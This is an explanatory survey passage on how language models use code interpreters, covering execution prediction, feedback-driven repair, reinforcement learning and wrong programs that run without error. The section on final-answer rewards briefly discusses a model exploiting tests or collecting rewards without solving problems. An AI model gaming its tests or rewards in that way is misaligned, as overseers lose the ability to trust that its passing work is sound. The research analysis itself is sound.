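The proof is simple, but its oracle resembles a database or a web search more than a Python interpreter, because nothing in the text-only model's input determines what the oracle will return. An interpreter follows public rules, which a model could in principle follow in text. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search tools.

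The proof also has a small gap. Lin and Xu argue that a tool-using model can do everything a text-only model can, since it can ignore the tool. This shows that every text-only solution still has some chance of appearing, but not that the chance stays above ε, because the model may now spend some of its attempts on code. In their experiment, 15.4% of 512 hard competition problems were solvable only with tools, and 1.8% only without them, over 256 attempts each.

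The other theorem is about length, and comes closer to what an interpreter does. Lin and Xu measure length in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A loop takes a few dozen tokens whether it runs ten times or ten million times, but writing out every pass takes more tokens as the number of passes grows. So for any token budget, some problem is too long to work through in text but short enough to write as a program.

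Lin and Xu write that a single problem size exceeds every token budget, but their proof fixes the budget first and then picks a size large enough to exceed it. Only the version in the proof is true. If each month of a loan takes 30 tokens, a 40-month loan needs about 1,200, and any larger budget is enough. Exceeding a budget of 100,000 tokens requires a loan of more than 3,333 months. The theorem establishes that text-only models have a limit, but not that any particular problem lies beyond it.

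Lin and Xu's argument also applies to methods rather than answers, because they count two solutions as the same only if they use the same core algorithm. A model that can't write out 4,000 months might still find the balance with the algebraic formula, which stays short however many months there are. The budget covers only tokens, so a program that needs a thousand years to finish still counts as feasible.

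Neither theorem addresses reliability. A solution is in the support if the model could produce it at all, even once in a thousand attempts. Lin and Xu's experiments therefore use pass@k, with *k* as high as 256. On the 512 competition problems, their tool-using version of Qwen3-8B solved 82.0% at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 68.4% for the text-only model. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 51.3%, which means that only about 63% of its attempts succeeded on the problems it solved at least once.

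The tool-using model also had extra training for the task, while the text-only model in this comparison appears to be the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so part of the gap may come from the training rather than the tools.

### Models that predict what code will do

In *MathCoder*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the comparison. They trained an open coding model, CodeLlama-34B, on solutions that mixed words, code and results, and taught it to predict the results as well. The same model averaged 35.1% on five sets of maths problems when it supplied its own results and 69.1% when Python supplied them. Predicted execution has improved a great deal since then.

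The gap was 12 points on simple word problems and 54 on a set called Mathematics. Here the model went on reasoning after each result, so a bad prediction could also spoil the later steps. Wang and colleagues then trained a version without teaching it to predict results. With Python running the code, its average was slightly higher, at 70.2%.

*Chain of Code* (2023) has a language model emulate only the steps that an interpreter can't run, and calls the model in this role an "LMulator". In an older method, Scratchpad, the model acts as the interpreter and tracks the program's variables itself. The results from Tong and from Wang support limiting the model to the steps that an interpreter can't run.

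By 2025, models trained to reason at length could trace short programs quite well. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet on 427 Python programs, each with twelve inputs. The models predicted 85% to 98% of outcomes correctly, depending on the model and the kind of input. They failed about twice as often on extreme inputs, such as empty lists and very large numbers, as on ordinary ones.

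Abdollahi and colleagues sorted the failures into nine types. Nearly half were computation errors, many of them basic. Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9, and it counted 96 items in a list of 100. Other failures came from misreading conditions, skipping lines or miscopying the final answer. One program computed an MD5 hash, a fixed-length code derived from a piece of text, and Claude gave the wrong hash. An interpreter computes the hash instantly, while a model would have to work through dozens of steps of exact binary arithmetic.

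The programs the models traced incorrectly had fewer branches on average than the ones they traced correctly. This fits the idea that carrying out the steps was often harder for these models than understanding the program.

Abdollahi and colleagues then took 439 computation errors, ran the miscalculated step in Python, and gave the model the correct value along with the sound part of its reasoning. This fixed 58% of the errors. The test was generous because people had already located the mistake and written the right line of code, while a model working alone would first have to notice the problem. In the remaining cases, the model sometimes failed to use the correct value or made a new mistake.

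Longer programs are still hard for current models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on 400 cases in Python and C++. Each case has a program and two inputs, one of which makes it run longer. In one case, a loop runs five times with one input and 1,002 times with the other. The model predicts the final output for both inputs, then the values of several variables partway through a loop and just after it.

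| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, long run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables inside a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest scores of the four models tested. Across the Python programs and all model settings, the longer input turned 528 right answers wrong and 147 wrong answers right. Chen, Bucur and colleagues warn that a longer input may also change the path through the program or the size of the numbers, so length may not be the whole cause. The final output is easier to predict than the variables that lead up to it, probably because the model can sometimes use a pattern to get the output without working through every step, while the questions about variables require several exact values at once.

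GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 predictions right on a long library routine for finding the minimum-cost flow through a network, and the other models got none right.

The scores come from one attempt per question, so they don't show whether a model would predict the same output twice. If each attempt to predict a short run's output had an independent 93% chance of being correct, four attempts would all be correct about 75% of the time. An interpreter running the same deterministic program gives the same output every time.

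Some developers train models specifically to predict what code will do when it runs. Meta's Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025) learned from records of real Python runs that list the variables after every line. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), these records cover more than 120 million functions. On a standard test of short functions, the model scored 88% when it wrote out every step in that format and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language, which took more than twice as many tokens. The benefit may be narrow, since Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment with a smaller version in which such training raised output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9% but left its score on real software repairs almost unchanged, at 18.4% compared with 18.6%.

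In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) found that text is one place where this model fails. The model evaluated individual string functions with 95.3% accuracy. If the errors were independent, its accuracy on five nested functions would be about 79%, but it was 25%. On numbers, lists and other kinds of data, the model got a small set of five-function examples all right. Rahmani blames the way models divide text into tokens, since a small change can turn the same letters nearby into different tokens.

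Rahmani also had the model follow a long series of instructions that shuffled the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. Usually the first error was a miscopied instruction rather than an incorrect shuffle, and everything after it was wrong. When he supplied the correct instruction at each step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. An interpreter can't miscopy instructions in this way, because it reads each one from the program itself.

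Prediction can still be worthwhile when real runs are slow. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) cites machine-learning tasks that can take up to nine hours to run. It trains models to simulate their own programs on test cases, so they can choose the most promising of several candidates or repair one before anything runs.

Prediction can beat execution when the program is likely to be wrong. *DuET* (2026) studies how to work out what a program should output from a description of the task. The model can generate code to be run, or write looser pseudocode and work through it without executing it. With GPT-4 Turbo, following pseudocode was often more accurate for calculations of up to about 100 steps, because the model could use the context of the task to get past a mistaken line that Python would execute as written. On longer calculations, the model's own errors became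 the bigger problem, so *DuET* combines the two approaches. GPT-4 Turbo is from 2024, and the length at which running code becomes more accurate has probably changed since then.

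## Reading results, correcting errors and learning to do both

The programs in Tong and colleagues' experiment ran only once, but in the full loop the model can read an error message and try again. A better second attempt doesn't prove that the feedback helped, because the attempt might have succeeded even if the model had ignored the message.

### What comes back from a run

An error message identifies the line where the program stopped. That is enough to fix a misspelt name, but not to tell whether later lines work or whether the method was right.

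A printed value bears on the question itself, but the model has to judge whether it is sensible, as when the loan program prints 40 and 120.09. A failed test shows that the program's output is wrong, because somebody has already worked out the right output for that input, and the model can compare the two. Programming exercises usually come with such tests, but maths questions rarely do, since the right output is what the model is trying to find.

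*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied code repair on programming contest problems. For each failed test, the system returns the input, expected output and actual output. If the program crashed, ran too long or used too much memory, the system reports that instead.

One of the problems gives a lower and an upper limit and asks for the largest remainder from dividing one whole number within those limits by another that is no larger. The model's first program answered with half the upper limit, rounded down. For the limits 8 and 26 this gives 13, but the failed test showed that the right answer was 12. The second program tried every divisor, which would have taken about two minutes on the largest test, and the feedback was that it ran too long. The third program divided the upper limit by the first whole number above half of it and returned the remainder. Dividing 26 by 14 leaves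 12, and this program passed every test.

The failed test ruled out a formula. The timeout ruled out a slow method but did not show whether its answers were right.

More detailed feedback is not always better. *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024) compared four levels of detail, from a pass or fail to a debugger's record of the variables. It found that detailed feedback could make a model's programs more alike. This is a disadvantage when the model has many attempts, because similar programs tend to fail together.

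### From a crash to a working program

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a repair that starts with a crash. The question is how many amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents a "greedy" method pays with the fewest possible coins, given coins worth 1, 10 and 25 cents. The method always takes the largest coin that doesn't exceed the amount left.

The model wanted to test a few amounts before counting. Its program was roughly this, with some lines left out:

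```python
def test_amounts(amounts):
    for n in amounts:
        greedy_result = greedy(n)
        ...
```

The interpreter stopped at the third line and returned an error:

```
NameError: name 'greedy' is not defined
```

The model commented that the functions had to be in the same scope, so it may have expected a definition from elsewhere to carry over. It then wrote the program again with the missing function included, along these lines:

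```python
def greedy(n):
    coins = 0
    for value in [25, 10, 1]:
        coins = coins + n // value
        n = n % value
    return coins
```

This time the program ran. For each of five amounts, it printed the number of coins the greedy method uses and the smallest number possible. The two numbers matched for 1, 10, 25 and 1,000 cents, but for 42 cents they were 9 and 6. The greedy method fails there because it pays with a 25, a 10 and seven 1s instead of four 10s and two 1s.

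The model's final answer, 610, was correct. The greedy method fails whenever the amount is at least 25 cents and leaves a remainder of 5 to 9 or 15 to 19 when divided by 25. These amounts make up 390 of the 1,000.

This repair was easy because the error message included the name of the missing function, and the model could supply it without rethinking how it handled the coins. If the model had listed the coins in the wrong order, the function would have returned wrong counts without raising an error.

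### Feedback or just another try

In some early attempts at self-correction, the model reviewed its own answer without any outside feedback. Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that such review often failed to improve the reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

More recent results are mixed. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) made models think for longer before writing their final code by inserting the word "wait" when a model was about to stop thinking, twice per question. This gave the model more time but no new information. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell in five of six categories of problem and stayed the same in the sixth. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 improved in all six, for example from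 18.6% to 23.3% in maths, but it had started lower than Qwen3-8B in every category.

Feedback from real execution adds information, but each repair uses an attempt. A model could instead use the same number of attempts to write fresh programs, which are then tested so that the best can be kept. According to Gehring and colleagues, *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2024) found that fresh programs were competitive with repairs, and that several rounds of repair were not effective.

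Gehring and colleagues made the same comparison on CodeContests, a set of hard contest problems. Each model could write up to three programs per problem and submit one. They tested two Llama models before and after training them to use feedback, and also tested GPT-4o.

| Model | Three fresh programs | Up to three attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 9.7% | 16.0% |
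| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 30.3% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 24.3% |

(The paper's text sometimes gives 38.0% instead of 40.1%.) Without the training, feedback made almost no difference. The untrained Llama models often returned the same program even after feedback showed an error in it. After training, feedback raised the larger model's score by about ten points and the smaller model's by about six, although the smaller model got slightly worse at writing programs from scratch.

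Zheng and colleagues also found that plain repair hurt GPT-4o, which solved 27.6% of the problems with fresh programs and 23.1% with repairs. When they added prompts that made the model reason about the problem in words, repairs did better, solving 31.5% compared with 29.0% for fresh programs. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model they tested, went from 31.8% to 40.1%. They report the best of many prompts, so these gains are probably somewhat too high. Still, it seems that a model has to reason about an error message to benefit from it, and most newer models reason at length without special prompts.

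These comparisons don't show whether the trained models were reading the feedback or had just become better at producing a different program each time. Gehring and colleagues tested this by replacing the real feedback with feedback on a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. They still ended the conversation as soon as a program passed the visible tests.

With unrelated feedback, the trained models repaired far fewer errors. Their success rate on a single try was lower than with real feedback, and the gap grew as they got more attempts within each try. But pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds, fell only slightly. So the models could often reach a solution just by trying different programs, and real feedback helped them reach it more consistently.

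The control is imperfect. Even with unrelated feedback, a model could infer that its last program had failed, because otherwise the conversation would have ended. A message about the wrong program may also be worse than no message, in which case the drop overstates the value of real feedback.

In another experiment, Gehring and colleagues trained the 8B model without feedback, giving it only the instruction "Give it another try" after each program. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% for the model trained with feedback. Some of the difference may be because the model without feedback always had to write three programs, even if an earlier one had passed the visible tests, so it could replace a good program with a bad one.

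### When failed code stays in the context

Failed code is common even in responses that reach the correct answer. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* examined 960 responses from a model trained to use an interpreter, with 16 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. Code that failed to run appeared in 39.4% of the 345 correct responses and 64.0% of the 615 incorrect ones.

The study suggests that errors can be useful because they force the model to revise its work, but its own percentages give this only limited support. The table below converts those percentages into approximate counts and uses them to calculate how often each kind of response was correct.

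| What happened to the code | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Every block ran | 430 | 49% |
| A block failed, but the last one ran | 43 | 40% |
| The last block failed | 487 | 24% |

Responses that recovered from an error were correct more often than those that ended on one, but only 43 recovered, and only about 17 of those were correct. About 119 other responses were correct even though their last block of code failed, perhaps because the model finished in words or relied on an earlier result. Most of the 39.4% therefore comes from responses that reached the right answer without repairing the code. Problem difficulty may also explain part of the pattern, since hard problems probably cause both more crashes and more wrong answers.

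The proportion also depends on the model. In the Feng and colleagues experiments, the last block of code ran in nearly all correct responses.

In 36.0% of the incorrect responses, all the code ran. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* warns that such code can end the reasoning too early, because the model tends to accept the output without checking it. An error message at least shows that something is wrong. Still, responses in which all the code ran were correct about twice as often as those that ended on a failure.

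Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PRUNETIR*, studied how repeated failures affect later reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B an interpreter and up to 50 rounds per problem. On AIME 2024, its correct solutions averaged 2.0 failed interpreter calls, and its incorrect solutions averaged 14.6. In at least half of the incorrect solutions that used the interpreter, every call failed. When the model recovered from an error, it usually did so within a few rounds. If it hadn't recovered by then, it tended to stay stuck.

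Their method intervenes while the model is working, without any further training. Once the model has fixed an error, the software deletes the failed versions from the context and keeps the one that worked. If the code is still failing after two more rounds, the software deletes the whole episode and restarts the model from the point just before the error. If that happens twice in a row, the model has to continue in words instead of code for a while. The table shows these steps added one at a time.

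| Qwen3-8B with an interpreter | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.1% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Deleting failures after a repair | 64.5% | 52.9% | 31.9% |
| Also restarting when stuck | 69.6% | 58.8% | 35.5% |
| Also falling back on words | 72.7% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

The first step is the most direct test of whether old failures do harm, because it only removes errors that the model has already fixed. It added one to two points, a small effect but consistent in direction across all three tests. Restarting added much more, which fits the older finding about fresh programs, since a restart is a fresh attempt that keeps the good part of the work.

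The model repeated fewer mistakes when its faulty code was removed from its context. On AIME 2024, the average number of syntax errors that came back after a successful repair fell from 0.60 to 0.13. Zhang and colleagues note that a stuck model may copy its faulty code, which it can't do once that code is gone.

The method also reduces the number of calls a solution needs. With it, 95% of solutions needed ten or fewer, while without it at least one in twenty reached the limit of 50. But the software detects failures by their error messages, so a program that runs and gives a wrong result stays in the context.

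### If the tool returns a wrong value

The studies discussed so far used a reliable interpreter. But a tool can return a wrong value without an error message, for instance because of a bug or an outdated record. None of these studies gave a model a plausible wrong value and measured how often the model detected it.

The unrelated feedback in the Gehring and colleagues experiment comes closest, because those messages were false for the program in question. However, the researchers measured whether the final program worked, not whether the model noticed that something was wrong. Output from a different problem should also be much easier to recognise than a slightly wrong number. Models tend to accept the output of code that ran, which suggests that they would miss many slightly wrong numbers, but how many is unknown.

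In principle, a model can catch some of these errors with a rough estimate. In the loan example, 12,000 divided by 350 is a little over 34, so the borrower needs at least 35 payments even without interest. This estimate would rule out an answer of 30 from a faulty tool, but not an answer of 41. To catch that error, the model would need a second calculation that doesn't share the fault, such as the algebraic formula, which gives 40.

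### Learning from attempts

Since untrained models got so little from feedback, developers now train models to use an interpreter, usually starting with imitation. Feng and colleagues took written solutions to maths problems, replaced the manual calculations with code and its output, removed the solutions with wrong final answers, and trained a model to reproduce the rest. This teaches the model the basic format and gives it examples of when code is useful.

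Reinforcement learning comes next. The model now learns from its own attempts, in a cycle that repeats for hundreds of steps:

1. The model attempts a batch of problems, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Whenever it writes a block of code, a sandbox runs the code, and the model continues from the real output or error message.
3. When the attempt ends, a simple rule compares the final answer with the known one. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns −1.
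4. The training algorithm makes the model's choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The last step skips the interpreter's output, which the model didn't write. Training on that output would teach the model to predict what the interpreter returns. Feng and colleagues and *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* both exclude it to keep training stable. In the earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model also did slightly better when it had not learned to predict results.

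Algorithms differ in how they judge which attempts are better. GRPO, a common one, compares several attempts at the same problem. If *r*ᵢ is the reward of attempt *i* and *r̄* is the average reward of the group, the attempt's advantage is *r*ᵢ − *r̄*, usually divided by the spread of the rewards. Suppose two of five attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.4, so before any division each success has an advantage of 0.6 and each failure has an advantage of −0.4. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

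Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, worked out what this implies for the choice of problems. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, the average squared advantage before any division is:

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*G*)

This is largest when *p* is one half, so they estimated *p* for each problem from 20 attempts, scored each one as 4*p*(1 − *p*), and started training with the highest-scoring problems. A problem the model solves 10 times out of 20 scores 1, while one it solves 2 or 18 times scores 0.36.

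### What the training achieved

Chen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 107 kinds of reasoning and planning task and tested them on 37 others. The table shows the average accuracy on the test tasks for the largest model (14 billion parameters) and for GPT-4o.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, words only | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B with interpreter, untrained | 44.4% |
| After imitation | 60.1% |
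| After imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.6% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning in the chosen order | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o, words only | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o with interpreter | 70.9% |

Giving the untrained model an interpreter added only 0.3 points. Over half of the total 28-point gain came from imitating GPT-4o's correct solutions, and most of the rest depended on the order of the problems.

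The final model scored 1.5 points higher than GPT-4o, its teacher. But the test tasks came from the same three collections as the training tasks, which gave the smaller model an advantage, so this small lead is not strong evidence that it uses an interpreter better than GPT-4o does.

Training on these tasks might have helped even without a tool. Chen, Liu and colleagues checked this for the imitation stage by training their 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of solutions written either only in words or as a single program. Both versions improved less than the one that could run code repeatedly.

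Feng and colleagues made a similar comparison for reinforcement learning, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With a code interpreter, the model reached 67.0% on AIME 2024 after 400 training steps. A version that reasoned only in words, and first went through its own imitation stage, reached 40.0% after 1,080 steps. On AIME 2025 the scores were 49.3% and 36.7%. Each exam has only 30 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain even though the scores are averages over 32 runs. The number of steps is also a poor measure of training time, because running the code takes time too.

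By the end of training, about 98% of the model's responses included code, its programs were nearly five times as long, and its responses were 40% shorter overall. Self-correction became more common early on and then declined. Feng and colleagues think the model needed fewer corrections as its code improved. However, they detected corrections by looking for words such as "oops" and "wait" after failed code, so the model may also have stopped commenting on its mistakes.

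Some trained models also check results that came back without an error. Chen, Liu and colleagues describe a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The model's first search program timed out after 60 seconds, so it switched to a more efficient search, which found a list of moves. It then wrote another program to replay the moves and confirm that they led to the goal. Such checks became much more common during reinforcement learning. They can catch an illegal move, but the same model writes both the solution and the check, so if it has misunderstood the rules, the check may contain the same mistake.

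### Habits that go with success

In June 2026, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues examined whether habits like these explain why some models reason better with an interpreter. They used a larger language model to label four behaviours in the responses of three models: checking intermediate results, backtracking after a failed approach, splitting the problem into parts, and working backwards from the goal.

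Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the three models at 66.5%, backtracked in 44% of its responses. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracies of 36.2% and 10.3%, backtracked in 9% and 7%. But the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that backtracking caused the difference in accuracy.

A training experiment gives better evidence. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the example solutions so that they displayed the four behaviours, then trained models in the same way as Feng and colleagues, with either the original or the rewritten examples. These are the average scores on three maths tests after reinforcement learning:

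| Model | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 65.6% |

The rewritten examples helped the two weaker models but considerably harmed the strongest, Qwen3-8B. It seems that training can teach a model to look careful without making it more accurate. Qwen3-8B already had these habits, and the new examples may have replaced a style of reasoning that worked better for it. Consistent with this, the rewritten examples did help a version of Qwen3-8B from before its later training.

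### What a final-answer reward leaves unchecked

Reinforcement learning rewards only success, so researchers don't have to decide which habits are good. Feng and colleagues gave no extra reward for code that runs, to reduce the risk that the model would learn to collect rewards without solving problems. Chen, Liu and colleagues added only a small reward for correct formatting and a small penalty for using more than six rounds. Gehring and colleagues based the main reward on whether the final program passed all the tests, which risks teaching a model to exploit the tests.

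None of these rewards checks the reasoning in between. GRPO gives everything the model wrote in an attempt the same advantage, from the decisive step to a mistake that did not affect the result. An attempt can therefore count as a failure because of a slip in the last line of a sound argument, or as a success because two errors cancelled out.

This could easily happen with the coin problem. Suppose the model concludes that, from 25 cents upwards, the greedy method fails for remainders of 10 to 19, when the correct ranges are 5 to 9 and 15 to 19. The wrong rule also excludes exactly 390 amounts, so the model's answer would still be 610 and earn the full reward. Yet the rule implies that the greedy method fails for 35 cents, which the method pays with just two coins. The five amounts in the repaired program's output would not have exposed the mistake, because they fit both rules.

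## Wrong programs that run without an error

An interpreter can't detect an error in translating the question into a program, because it receives only the program. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, 51% of cases failed under perfect execution, and most of these ended in a wrong answer with no error message.

### The loan at the wrong rate

The loan program turned 8.4% a year into 0.7% a month by dividing by twelve. Another convention treats 8.4% as an effective yearly rate, meaning the total growth over a year once interest has been charged on earlier interest. Twelve monthly charges then have to multiply up to 1.084, which makes the monthly rate about 0.674%. A model that made this assumption would change one line:

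```python
rate = 1.084 ** (1 / 12) - 1
```

The interpreter would return:

```
40 42.92
```

The loan still takes 40 payments, but the last one is about 43 instead of about 120. If the question had asked only for the number of payments, the wrong program would have given the right answer.

Some obvious checks miss this mistake.

| Check | Result | Exposes the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program again | 40 and 42.92 again | No |
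| Use the algebraic formula with the same rate | The same last payment | No |
| Estimate without interest | At least 35 payments | No |
| Check the units | Both rates are fractions per month | No |
| Try a special case, a loan at 0% | Both programs give 35 payments, the last one 100 | No |
| Put the first month back into the question | 0.7% of 12,000 is 84, but the program charges 80.93 | Yes |
| Have someone else read the question and write a program | 120.09 against 42.92 | Yes, if they read the rate correctly |

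A units check would catch a cruder error, such as charging 8.4% every month. Testing the special case of a zero rate doesn't reveal the error here because both conventions give the same result. A useful special case must be one where the competing readings give different results.

Substitution works here because the question gives the lender's monthly rate, 0.7%. If it had given only "8.4% a year, charged monthly", both readings would fit the wording, and someone would have to check the loan agreement.

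### How independent is a second reading?

A model's mistakes are not independent of each other, so a second reading catches fewer of them than it would if they were. Two independent readers who each misread a question 10% of the time would both misread it only 1% of the time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examined coding agents that produced wrong fixes for software problems without any sign of trouble. When a model failed a task this way on all five runs, its five wrong fixes were nearly identical. Different models also failed on many of the same tasks. Of the tasks that GPT-5 or Llama 4 failed this way, both failed about half. Still, on 16 tasks only one of the four models failed this way, so a second reading by a different model is worth having.

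Models can misread a task in the same way because it looks familiar. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) describes models mistaking a task for a well-known type of problem and overlooking the details that make it different. Two models trained on similar textbooks might well make the same mistakes.

Models often misread problems when translating them into formal languages. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), 39.1% of the failures on constraint problems were programs that ran to a result but encoded the wrong problem. On planning problems, so were all the failures by the two hosted models.

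*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) found wrong answers of this kind from every combination of model and programming approach it tested. When the models wrote Python that called a ready-made solver, at least 83.8% of their wrong answers broke a rule of the original problem. This is encouraging for substitution, because a checker can compare a proposed timetable with each written rule without knowing how the program found it. This check is less useful for the other wrong answers, which obeyed the rules but missed a better solution.

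### Asking the model to check itself with code

In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of checking on MATH, a set of competition problems. They told GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could run Python, to solve each problem and then verify the answer with more code. If the check came out false, the model revised its solution. They also had the model attempt each problem 16 times and chose the final answer by a vote that gave more weight to answers that passed their check.

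| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Interpreter, no explicit check | 69.7% |
| Check in words | 69.3% |
| Check with code | 73.5% |
| Check with code and weighted vote over 16 attempts | 84.3% |

Checking in words didn't help, but checking with code added about four points. Part of the larger gain in the last row must come from having 16 attempts, although the weighted vote did better than an ordinary one.

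On average, 4.1% of the answers that passed their check were wrong. The gain was 8.4 points in number theory but only 0.6 in geometry, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is because geometry often needs diagrams. Number theory probably also has more answers that a program can substitute back into the problem.

MATH problems mostly leave little room for misreading, so the 95.9% may not hold for a loan problem. A model that had misread the rate could simulate 40 payments at 0.674%, confirm that the balance reached zero, and mark its answer as verified. The check can catch this mistake only if it starts again from the wording of the question.

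### Forty primes in a row

A program can also translate a question correctly but cover only part of it. Suppose the question is whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. A model might test the first 40 values:

```python
from sympy import isprime
print(all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(40)))
```

The interpreter returns `True`. The values of *n*² + *n* + 41 start at 41, 43 and 47 and reach 1,601 at *n* = 39, and all of them are prime. But at *n* = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41², because 40² + 40 is 40 × 41, and adding another 41 makes 41 × 41.

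Testing further would have found this exception, but no fixed number of tests is enough in general. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that at least half of the whole numbers from 1 up to any limit above 1 have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This first fails at a limit of 906,150,257.

When a question has only finitely many cases, running all of them is a proof. The coin problem in the previous section covered amounts from 1 to 1,000 cents, so a program could settle it by trying every amount. A single case can also disprove a general claim, as *n* = 40 does here. Sometimes an argument reduces infinitely many cases to a few. Checking one even number and one odd number is enough to show that *n*² + *n* is always even, but only because the parity of *n* determines the parity of the result, which the program can't establish.

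### Tool-induced myopia

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) investigated whether an interpreter encourages models to replace arguments with tests like these, which they call "tool-induced myopia". In their main example, a model without tools derives the minimum of an expression step by step, while the same model with an interpreter searches for it numerically, and both approaches give the right answer.

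They collected 1,679 competition problems for which a language model judged Python to be useful but not sufficient. They used 1,000 for testing and kept the rest for training. Seven models solved the test problems with and without an interpreter, and the researchers applied four measures:

- accuracy, the share of correct final answers
- miss rate, the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks
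- win rate, how often GPT-5, acting as judge, found fewer errors in one version's solution than in the other's
- step score, a rating of the individual steps by a smaller model trained for that purpose.

The last three cover only problems with correct final answers. In each cell below, the first number is without the interpreter and the second is with it. All are percentages, and a lower miss rate is better.

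| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 52.7 → 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
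| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 54.6 → 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, accuracy rose by 5.5 points while all three measures of reasoning got worse. The paper's abstract reports that models without tools won "up to 41.5% more often". This is the relative difference between GPT-4.1-mini's 58.6 and 41.4. The absolute gap is 17 points, and the average gap is about five.

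Claude Opus 4 shows an equally large gap in the opposite direction: the judge preferred its reasoning with the interpreter in 58.6% of comparisons. O4-mini also did slightly better with it. These two models account for more than four fifths of the total gain in accuracy, while the other five gained only 1.3 points on average. So the judge preferred the interpreter-assisted reasoning of the models whose accuracy improved most, which doesn't fit well with a simple trade-off between right answers and good reasoning.

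The measures also give conflicting results. With the interpreter, Claude Opus 4 won more comparisons, but its step score fell by 20 points. The step scores rank GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring models have trouble with long solutions. The miss rate is the most consistent measure. It rose for all seven models, but by only 0.7 to 5 points, and it can penalise a valid solution that uses a different method from the reference.

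GPT-5 is both the judge and one of the models being evaluated. It might also give higher ratings to solutions that look like written proofs. The researchers read some solutions themselves, ten per model from those their measures marked as most suspicious, and found myopia in 54.3% of them. This confirms that the problem exists, but because the sample was selected for suspicious solutions, the figure is a poor guide to how common the problem is.

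With the interpreter, arithmetic errors became rarer, but errors of logic and unsupported assumptions became more common. The gap in reasoning also widened with more tool calls, but harder problems probably need more calls, so the calls may not be the cause. These results are consistent with earlier evidence that a run without errors can end the reasoning too soon.

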